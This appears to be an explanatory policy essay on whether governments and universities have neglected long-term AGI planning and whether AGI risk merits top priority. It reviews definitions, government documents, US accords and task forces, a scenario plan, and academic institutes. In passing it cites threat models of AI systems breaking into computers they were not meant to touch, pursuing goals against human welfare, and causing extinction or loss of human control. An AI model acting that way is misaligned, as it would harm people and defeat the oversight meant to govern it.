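# Why governments and universities have been slow to plan for AGI, and the case for ranking its risks with climate change and extreme poverty

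## The claim of neglect and the claim of priority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where that line falls. Some think existing systems have already crossed it, others expect systems to cross it within a few years or much later, and a few think the concept is poorly defined. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build AGI, and a growing number of scientists, executives and politicians warn that it could cause enormous harm, even human extinction.

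People who give this warning usually also claim that governments and universities have neglected long-term planning for AGI, and that the risk belongs among the top public priorities, beside problems such as climate change and extreme poverty. Both claims depend on a few terms that writers use in different ways.

### AGI and superintelligence

Whether the leading language models of 2025 and early 2026 count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad mental abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, gave each a weight of 10 points, and adapted human tests to measure them. A system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, so on this definition AGI had not arrived.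 It is harder to tell from the scores how far off it was. The total would reach 100 around 2028 if it kept rising by 30 points every two years, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so there is no trend in that ability to extrapolate.

A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) looked at much the same generation of systems in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this conclusion mistakes high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world.

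Researchers at Google DeepMind have also proposed a graded definition, in which a system moves from "emerging" through "competent" to "expert" AGI as it outperforms a larger share of skilled adults. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that current systems count as emerging on that scale but fall short of competent. He also cites Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the DeepMind definition as infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform that well across so many tasks. These sources disagree about whether AGI already exists, could arrive in five years, or is impossible, and much of that disagreement is about what the term should cover.

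Whether a system acts on its own probably matters more for planning around the risk than whether it is called AGI, and definitions of AGI treat this unevenly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult test does not state whether good answers to prompts are enough. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, describes a more independent system in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, an essay from about 2025. His AGI edits its own code, pursues objectives autonomously and phones people when it needs something from them. A government could reasonably believe that AGI that only answers prompts exists and still have years to prepare for the kind Glenn describes.

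Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. The US government has recently begun using the term more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact. A federal document from late 2026 with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot in a benefits office.

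The problem also arises in Congress. According to its summary, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is close to an ordinary definition of AGI, and if Chen and colleagues are right, it arguably includes products already on sale. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives a higher threshold, AI that surpasses people in most fields, and a separate test for systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Sanders and Casar introduced their bills in September 2026, and neither had become law by November.

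### What would count as a strategy, and what counts as neglect

A long-term strategy for AGI names AGI or its equivalent, states what the institution would do for each of several possible arrival dates, and assigns money and responsibility to each action. Most AI policy has other purposes. Governments encourage businesses to adopt AI, pay for training, protect personal data and subsidise computing. Much of this may be worth doing whether or not AGI arrives, but a minister could do all of it and still not know what to change if AGI came in 2029 or in 2045.

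The renamed US policy tests the distinction well because it sounds so much like a plan for AGI. *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the federal government's AI website, describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence". The initiatives on its front page are an education programme, a presidential challenge and a pledge to America's youth. Apart from the new name, this is general AI policy. The same goes for the stated purpose of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is to speed up adoption and avoid burdensome regulation while agencies coordinate on new national security concerns. Those concerns could overlap with an AGI plan, but coordinating on current capabilities doesn't amount to one.

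Few people plan for several possible AGI dates. *Preparing despite uncertainty the grand challenges of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, takes a list of challenges that other writers drew up with early AGI in mind and works out what those challenges would mean if AGI came after 2030.

"Neglect" can mean that an institution has written nothing about AGI, funded no work on it, or made nobody responsible for it.

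- **Nothing written.** Glenn makes this complaint about the United Nations. The General Assembly has passed two resolutions on AI, one on a US initiative and one on a Chinese initiative, and member states have adopted a Global Digital Compact. In his view these texts brought attention to current forms of AI and left AGI out.
- **Nothing funded.** Taken literally this is false. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of the whole field, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that governments are among the backers of a British project on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The foundation's money is private, though, so it does little to rebut a charge against governments.
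- **Nobody responsible.** An essay from The Ethics Centre describes the institutions for preventing a loss of human control over AI as a handful of underfunded national safety institutes plus some voluntary commitments, with no binding treaty. The Sanders and Casar bills would fill the gap in one country by creating a cabinet-level agency with power to supervise the most advanced systems.

A ministry can publish a thoughtful paper on AGI that commits it to nothing, and a research council can fund excellent work that no official has to read. The claim that governments have neglected AGI can therefore be true of their budgets even when they have published or funded good research on it.

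A problem can also be neglected in a relative sense, if it receives little money and work for its size. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, makes this kind of argument. The group estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change and far fewer than it thinks the scale of the problem warrants. One could check the headcount, but whether it is too low depends on how big the problem is. Anyone who argues for neglect in this sense has therefore already assumed a good part of the case for priority.

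### Two claims, and why they are separate

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which people survive under the permanent control of a machine or a dictator would count as such a loss. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over the possible outcomes. For AGI, those outcomes include much more than extinction. Glenn's list includes help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on power grids and hospitals, mass unemployment, and an extreme concentration of power, each with its own probability and severity.

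With those terms the explanatory claim has two premises:

1. Governments and universities have little or no long-term strategy for AGI.
2. They have been slow for four main reasons: (A) nobody knows when AGI will arrive; (B) decision-makers are not aware of the issue; (C) present-day AI problems, such as bias, fraud and job loss, absorb their attention; (D) they believe that people overestimate the risk.

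The normative claim, about what institutions ought to do, has two premises and a conclusion:

3. A problem whose expected harm is as large as that of today's top-tier priorities should join them, which means standing institutions, a large budget and the attention of heads of government.
4. The expected harm from AGI is that large.
5. So AGI should be a top-tier priority.

All four reasons reflect how people actually think about AGI. Glenn responds to critics who call new UN mechanisms for AI premature, an argument similar to reason A, and he wants a special session of the General Assembly partly because he thinks world leaders are unaware of what is coming. AlgorithmWatch objects that talk of AGI as destiny pushes aside democratic governance, planetary boundaries and corporate accountability. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* observes that policymakers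 tend to dismiss existential concerns as overblown.

A reason can explain neglect without justifying it. The clearest case is lack of awareness. If a minister has never come across a serious account of AGI, that explains why her department has no plan but doesn't excuse it. Reason D explains inaction whether or not the belief is true, but justifies it only if the belief is true. Uncertain timing might both explain and justify inaction, since waiting for better information is sometimes sensible, though it sometimes means acting too late. A good argument for delay can also justify inaction without explaining it, if nobody in government ever considered the argument.

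Either claim can also be true without the other. Premises 1 and 2 could still be accurate if the expected harm from AGI turned out to be tiny, in which case the neglect would be harmless. And if every large government adopted a serious AGI strategy next year, premise 1 would be out of date, but the expected harm might still be enormous. Advocates sometimes move from the claim of neglect to the claim of priority without noticing, but showing that officials had bad reasons for ignoring AGI does not show that the risk is large.

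The two claims share some evidence. If reason D is correct, premise 4 is false, and when AGI arrives affects both whether waiting is reasonable and how likely harm is within any given period. People who accept the numbers could still dispute premise 3, because they could rank problems by how much harm an extra dollar prevents instead of by how much harm there is.

### Priority beside what?

The best-known demand for priority is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention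 AGI or climate change, though the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed it, and it doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. The Center wanted to make the concern easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. The statement is evidence that many well-informed people take the risk seriously, but not of much more.

Glenn wants AGI ranked above every other problem. He calls for national licensing of AGI, a UN observatory to track progress towards it, an international certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency like the one for nuclear energy. His argument is mostly about urgency, since treaties take years, AGI may take fewer, and some of its effects may be irreversible. This is a decent argument for starting now, but a much weaker one for ranking AGI first, because he never compares its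 expected harm with that of another problem. He cites global warming as an example of how slowly the world negotiates, and as a problem AGI might help to fix.

Other writers also compare AGI with climate change, for different purposes. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from around 2022 on the OECD's AI policy website (the views are its authors' own), lists climate change with asteroids and nuclear war as possible existential risks, then ranks AGI as the greatest fear. 80,000 Hours and The Ethics Centre compare the people and institutions working on AGI with those working on climate change. An essay in TIME argues that AI policy can deal with current and future harms together, just as climate policy has to deal with both air pollution today and worse weather later. This argument challenges the assumption that AGI must wait behind present-day problems.

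What an advocate has to prove depends on which problems AGI is ranked with. Governments prepare for nuclear war and pandemics without expecting one in any given year, so an advocate who ranks AGI with them needs to show little more than a credible chance of disaster. Climate change is already under way, and decades of measurements and damage estimates support the case for acting on it, so people are likely to ask for similar evidence about AGI. Extreme poverty is the hardest comparison because it is certain to be harming identifiable people now, and some of the remedies are cheap and well tested. Anyone who ranks AGI with it has to say how much weight to give a possible future catastrophe against a death this year that a known sum of money could prevent.

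## What governments have and have not planned for AGI

Two teams of researchers have read many published government AI policies, one across eleven countries and the EU and the other across Africa, and both found almost nothing about AGI or the risks it might bring. They are probably right about the documents they read, but the US and UK governments had both discussed AGI by name in documents that neither team looked at.

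### Two studies of official documents

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official AI documents from the EU and from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US. They chose these countries because their documents were free to read online. They compared how each government handles risk, audits, transparency and public participation, and measured how often ten keywords, including "risk", "privacy", "ethic" and "liability", appeared as a share of all the words in each country's documents.

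"Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in Australia's documents, the same share as in the EU's AI Act, but only 0.046% of the words in China's. South Africa's documents use "ethic" more than those of any other country in the table. The authors write that none of these countries' documents addresses AGI.

That result can't come from the keyword table, because AGI isn't one of the ten keywords. Koundouri and colleagues write in the abstract that the documents fail to address AGI, and in the conclusions that the term doesn't appear in them. The second claim is easier to check but shows less, since rules can cover very capable systems without using the term. The AI Act, for instance, has rules for "general-purpose" models. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they list the lack of a consistent definition of AGI as a limitation. They say it makes it hard to judge whether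 current policies deal with AGI adequately.

They also suggest two reasons why lawmakers left the term out. Lawmakers may think their existing laws are adequate, or that special laws can wait until somebody has built AGI and a state or company has officially acknowledged it. Both are guesses, as the team worked from documents and publication data and didn't interview anyone. They are still fairly hopeful, because the number of academic papers on AI law is growing faster than the number on AGI. This seems like weak grounds for hope, since legislatures can ignore those papers.

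In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries, plus the Union's own. Because the collection was too small and too mixed for statistical text analysis, they read every document in full and rated it by hand. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how specific the government was about implementation, monitoring and enforcement.

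Iluobe and Selvan split safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" risks may grow as systems become more capable, and include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. A government with an AGI strategy would have to discuss most of these structural risks, though they aren't the same thing as AGI risk.

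All thirteen national strategies rated high for development. On safety they were spread out:

- Morocco and Nigeria rated high.
- Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda rated medium to high, and South Africa medium.
- Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low.

Even the governments with good safety ratings wrote mostly about proximate risks such as disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias and lost jobs. Governments gave structural risks little attention in both their strategies and their speeches. Leaders' speeches didn't always match their governments' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high for safety, but its speeches rated low. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain ambitions that a government can't carry out soon, so the speeches may be the better guide to what ministers care about. However, Iluobe and Selvan could only use speeches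 given on occasions where AI was the main subject.

The ratings are one team's judgement, and the authors don't report whether a second reader would have agreed. Their conclusion that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" also goes further than their findings, since Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms, which is arguably a worry about concentrated power. Neither problem changes the overall finding much, because the sample is made up of the African governments most engaged with AI, and most states on the continent have no national AI strategy.

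It is less clear what an AGI strategy for these countries should contain. Hardly any frontier AI development happens in Africa, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A strategy for Zambia would therefore be mostly about how to win a say in rules that other countries are writing, and what to do about jobs and dependence on foreign technology if AGI arrives from abroad, with little about supervising laboratories. Iluobe and Selvan think scarce resources explain some but not all of the lack of planning, since governments short of clinics and electricity put development first.

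### What the Athens sample left out

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The report discusses AGI by name but mostly uses the term "General AI", which it defines as a future system that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It describes a "broad chasm" between the narrow systems of the time and General AI, in a passage that the Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted. The Council's technology committee agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away.

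The committee then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy", as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns turned out to be justified. It still recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they would bring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI and wanted governments to take AGI more seriously, called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

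The US government considered AGI ten years ago and decided, for a stated reason, not to let it affect policy. The report suggests that officials knew about AGI but thought it was too far off to matter yet.

The UK went further in its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, which has a section on AI risk, safety and long-term development. The government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The Office for AI would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety, including whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. Central government would work with national security officials to consider both narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

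That is about half of a long-term strategy. It names AGI and makes somebody responsible for studying the risk. But the government didn't say what it would do if AGI came in ten years or in forty, and it didn't specify funding for these commitments.

The appendix to the Athens paper shows why neither document affected the result. For the US, Koundouri and colleagues analysed two Office of Management and Budget memos from April 2025, one about how federal agencies should use AI and one about how they should buy it. The second is an unlikely place to find a policy on AGI. For the UK, they used the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a House of Lords bill that had only reached its first reading. Some other countries' documents are much older, such as India's 2018 strategy and Norway's from 2020. For a Japanese bill still before parliament at the time, the appendix lists a newspaper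 article and a law firm's blog.

Recent laws and guidance are a reasonable sample for studying AI law, which was half of the team's subject. But they can show only that these documents had nothing on AGI in spring 2025, not that the governments had never considered it. Adding "AGI" to the keywords wouldn't have helped with the US or the UK, because the documents that discuss it weren't in the sample.

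The UK government discussed AGI in its main AI strategy in 2021 but, if the Athens team read the 2025 Action Plan correctly, left it out of its main AI plan four years later. This looks more like a change of priorities than ignorance, though the evidence is weak because the Action Plan is mainly about getting people to adopt AI.

Keyword searches now also produce false positives. Because of the US renaming order of September 2026, a search for "Super Intelligence" in federal documents will return plenty of results, many of them about ordinary software.

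### The United States in 2025 and 2026

US policy in 2025 was mostly about building and using more AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission, a programme for speeding up science with AI, lists the year's main steps. President Trump signed orders on AI education, on exports of American AI and on keeping "woke AI" out of government. In July he issued an AI Action Plan with nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. A government that expected AGI never to arrive could still want nearly all of these measures.

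The order of June 2026 was more useful for AGI. In it, the White House told agencies to quickly develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI systems. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the White House also asked for access to advanced models a month before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Early access is useful whenever AGI comes, because it gives officials some warning of what a system can do. But a month isn't long, and the order is mainly about cyberattacks. If officials discovered in that month that a model was far more capable than they expected, they would still need a plan for responding.

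Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day of the renaming order. According to a report relayed by IANS, an Indian news agency, each company should set up its own controls and a safety team, have outsiders audit or evaluate its work, and give a committee of its board the job of checking whether problems get fixed. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

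Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but no court or agency could enforce it. The administration chose this approach deliberately. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

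Good internal controls would matter a great deal if one of these companies built AGI. A system that breaks into computers its developers never meant it to touch is a small-scale example of the loss of control that many people fear. But despite its title, the Accord is a safety agreement for AI in general. None of its reported terms depend on how capable a system is, and it doesn't assign the government anything to do if a company announces AGI.

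Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its head and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office as its other leaders. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Having such senior leaders is not enough to make AI a top-tier priority in Washington.

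According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. It should also look at how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and at how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. By early December 2026, the Force had published neither a report nor a plan.

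There is reason to doubt that the plan, when it comes, will be about AGI. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he described the Force's task as keeping America the world leader in the technology. Clayton told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high". But Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* reports that Clayton must develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Those plans could easily include AGI, but "SI" in federal usage means any AI, and the threats may be familiar ones. In November, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud.

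It is also unclear how much the government intends to do itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

The most recent step was a meeting on 3 December between the task force and the companies that signed the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed:

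- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that monitor the alignment of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

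These deadlines make the Accord more concrete than it was in September, and they will make it obvious if a company does nothing. But they are deadlines for corporate paperwork, and none depends on when AGI might arrive.

### China, the EU, the UK and the UN

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents to each other. IANS notes that official AI talks between the two countries had resumed only in May, after a break that began in 2024. The incident channel could be valuable in a crisis, such as one side's system attacking the other's networks without orders from either government. The dialogue is harder to assess because Trump renamed AI that same month, so "superintelligence" could mean machines that outperform humanity or next year's chatbots. The agreement to talk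 also commits neither side to do anything if the talks fail.

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government here. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to meet standards on transparency, robustness, cybersecurity and risk mitigation, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines. The rules apply to the companies most likely to build AGI, whether it comes in three years or thirty. Koundouri and colleagues note that the Act also provides for periodic revisions so that lawmakers can respond to new challenges. But the Act regulates the conduct of companies, and it contains no instructions for the EU's own institutions if AGI were to put a large share of Europeans out of work or a foreign government were to gain sole control of it.

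The UK set up one of the first public bodies for testing advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute, which evaluates systems before and after release. The UK has no law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and the government's September 2026 AI update lists no bill to create one. The bill that Koundouri and colleagues examined would have created a central AI Authority to assess emerging risks, but it came from a member of the House of Lords, not the government. Without a law, the Institute depends heavily on companies' cooperation. The UK now has more expertise than it had when it wrote the 2021 strategy, but it still hasn't published a set of actions for different AGI arrival dates.

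AGI has come up most explicitly at the United Nations. Glenn, whose complaint about the UN's silence appears above, chaired an expert panel that reported in 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel addressed AGI by name and recommended much of what he argues for in his essay, but no member state has to act on its report. Later that year the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Both cover AI in general, and neither has authority over governments or companies.

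The table sets these steps against the definition of a long-term strategy.

| Step | Names AGI | Covers several arrival dates | Money for AGI work | Someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US report, 2016 | Yes | No, "at least decades" away | Recommends research, no sum | No |
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Yes | No | No sum | Yes, the Office for AI |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | No, according to Koundouri and colleagues | No | None specific to AGI | Yes, the Commission, for enforcement |
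| White House Accord, September 2026 | Only as a new name for AI | No | None announced | The companies themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Only as a new name for AI | No plan published by early December 2026 | None announced | Yes, Clayton |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Unclear | No | None announced | The two governments |
| UN expert panel, 2025 | Yes | Advice only | None | No |

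Since 2025, governments have made the most progress in assigning responsibility for AGI. But none of these governments has published an account of what it would do differently if AGI arrived in 2029, 2035 or 2045, and without one it is hard to say what the officials now in charge are responsible for.

A review of published documents would miss any classified plans for AGI. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies may well have such plans, and a task force under the director of national intelligence could easily write another. If one came to light, it would weaken the claim that governments have neglected AGI, but it would do little to help a health ministry, a school system or a small allied country that had never seen it.

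### A plan from outside government

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives some idea of what a detailed plan looks like. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to build superhuman AI ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario, Plan A, is the group's recommendation for avoiding both. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The agreement delays superintelligence until 2040 and prevents companies from fully automating AI research and development in 2030, as they otherwise would have.

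The plan depends on companies making all their AI research public, so that governments can see what is going on and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which, as the name suggests, each side could destroy the other's computing power. Separate supplements cover how to verify that countries are keeping to the agreement, handle covert AI projects, and secure the technology against theft, as well as the effects on the economy and the governance of space.

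The authors wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail a simple test. Anyone who tries to write, step by step, a plausible future in which a proposal works will usually find that it breaks somewhere or has side effects its supporters never mentioned. The authors applied this test to their own proposal first, and they ask critics to compare the result with existing plans, "if they can find any". Judging from the governments' published documents, such plans are hard to find.

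Plan A also has gaps. Its scenario follows one timeline, because a concrete story needs concrete dates. Plan A compares this scenario with four alternative plans, but these differ in how the US responds, not in when the technology arrives. It predicts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so it offers officials little help if AGI takes until 2050. The whole plan also depends on a 2029 agreement between two governments that by 2026 had got no further than a dialogue and an incident channel. Plan A is not binding on any government, and no treasury has set money aside for it.

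A government could fix some of this quite easily by taking a scenario like Plan A, writing versions of it for later dates and less cooperative rivals, and assigning each action to a department with a budget. Officials already know how to do this kind of work. The AI Futures Project points out that intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices all use scenario planning, and that the US military studies a possible conflict over Taiwan in great detail without knowing whether or when it will happen.

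## What universities have and have not done about AGI

Academics have researched the risks of AGI for about twenty years, though much of the best-known work came from a small institute that relied heavily on private donors. It is hard to tell how much universities teach about AGI. Very few universities seem to have planned for how AGI would affect them, and university AI strategies are mostly about assessment, teaching tools and efficiency.

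### Counting the research

Besides reading government documents, Koundouri and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a database of more than 240 million scholarly works, for papers published between 1980 and 2025. They found 1,015 on AGI and 1,639 on AI law. Output in both fields stayed low for decades and rose sharply after 2015. The US, China, Russia and the UK produced the most in both. Research on AGI has also spread from computer science to law, sociology, political science and economics.

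These counts are a poor measure of research on the risks. A paper on how to build AGI counts the same as one on how to control it. Researchers also write about the same dangers under other names, such as "superintelligence" or "existential risk", and a search for AGI can miss those papers. The totals probably include papers by company researchers, since the team sorted papers by country and not by type of employer. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one database is a limitation. They didn't count all AI papers, so their figures don't give the share of AI research that deals with AGI or safety.

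Their finding that AI law is growing faster than AGI research is also less certain than it looks. They fitted a curve to ten years of annual paper totals for each field and compared the slopes. The curves account for 98.5% of the variation in AI law and 99.7% in AGI, but the AI law curve has six adjustable coefficients, enough to closely follow almost any steadily rising series of ten points. In addition, the slope measures how many more papers a field publishes each year than the year before, so a bigger field can have a steeper slope while growing more slowly in percentage terms.

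### The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

The best-known academic centre for this work was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. They first worked on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, then moved towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that creating superintelligent AI would probably be humanity's final act, for good or ill.

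FHI also produced practical work. Owain Evans helped create a test that major developers still use to check whether AI systems give truthful answers. Katja Grace and others began a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI. Bostrom wanted his staff to have as few distractions as possible, so he excused them from teaching and put little pressure on them to publish in the usual journals.

In 2018 the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project pledged up to £13.3 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), this was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. In 2020 the Faculty froze the institute's fundraising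 and hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about why the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and its explanation differs greatly from the institute's. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Its staff complained to Ough about delays and paperwork. They joked that "the Oxford" was a unit of effort equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project there, was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide, but the project didn't expand because accepting the grant would have been too difficult administratively.

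*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that a university spokesperson called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The spokesperson gave no reason for the closure, so the case against FHI comes largely from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of university email and travelled without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its research scholars programme, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

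Sandberg (2024) concedes part of this in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writing that staff did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, but this admission is probably one of its more reliable parts because it criticizes his own side.

Early in 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light, soon after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of the effective altruism movement that FHI had helped to start. Neither event can explain a freeze that began in 2020. They may have made it harder for anyone at Oxford to defend the institute by late 2023, but that is conjecture.

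Neither side has suggested that Oxford closed the institute because it thought the risks of AGI weren't worth studying, so the closure is weak evidence that universities dismiss the subject. It is better evidence that they have trouble accommodating research on it, though this is only one case, and by most accounts the institute's director spent little time on the Faculty.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and it is still open. Its researchers study biotechnology, climate change and nuclear security as well as AI. They helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and in 2016 they launched a separate Cambridge centre on the opportunities and challenges of AI. They also helped set up a group for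 future generations in the UK Parliament and advised on similar research projects in Australia, the US and Britain.

Oxford's FHI lasted nineteen years, longer than the Cambridge centre has existed, so it is too early to conclude that Cambridge handled its centre better than Oxford did.

### Teaching

Courses about AGI are hard to count because a lecturer can spend a week on it in a course on machine learning, ethics or international relations without putting it in the title. The clearest evidence about teaching comes from people asking for more of it. In *3 big questions to prepare leaders for the age of artificial intelligence*, Kang, a graduate of Oxford's school of government, says that students who start university now may graduate into a world with superintelligence if predictions from people at the leading AI companies are right. He wants universities to prepare them for it. This is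 one graduate's view that there is a gap in teaching, and it doesn't show how wide the gap is.

FHI trained people through doctoral scholarships, a summer programme for undergraduates and Cotton-Barratt's programme for young researchers. These reached few people, most of whom were already interested. A civil engineer or a nurse who finishes a degree in 2026 has probably heard a good deal about using chatbots honestly but may have heard nothing about AGI, which could affect their careers far more.

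### What university AI strategies cover

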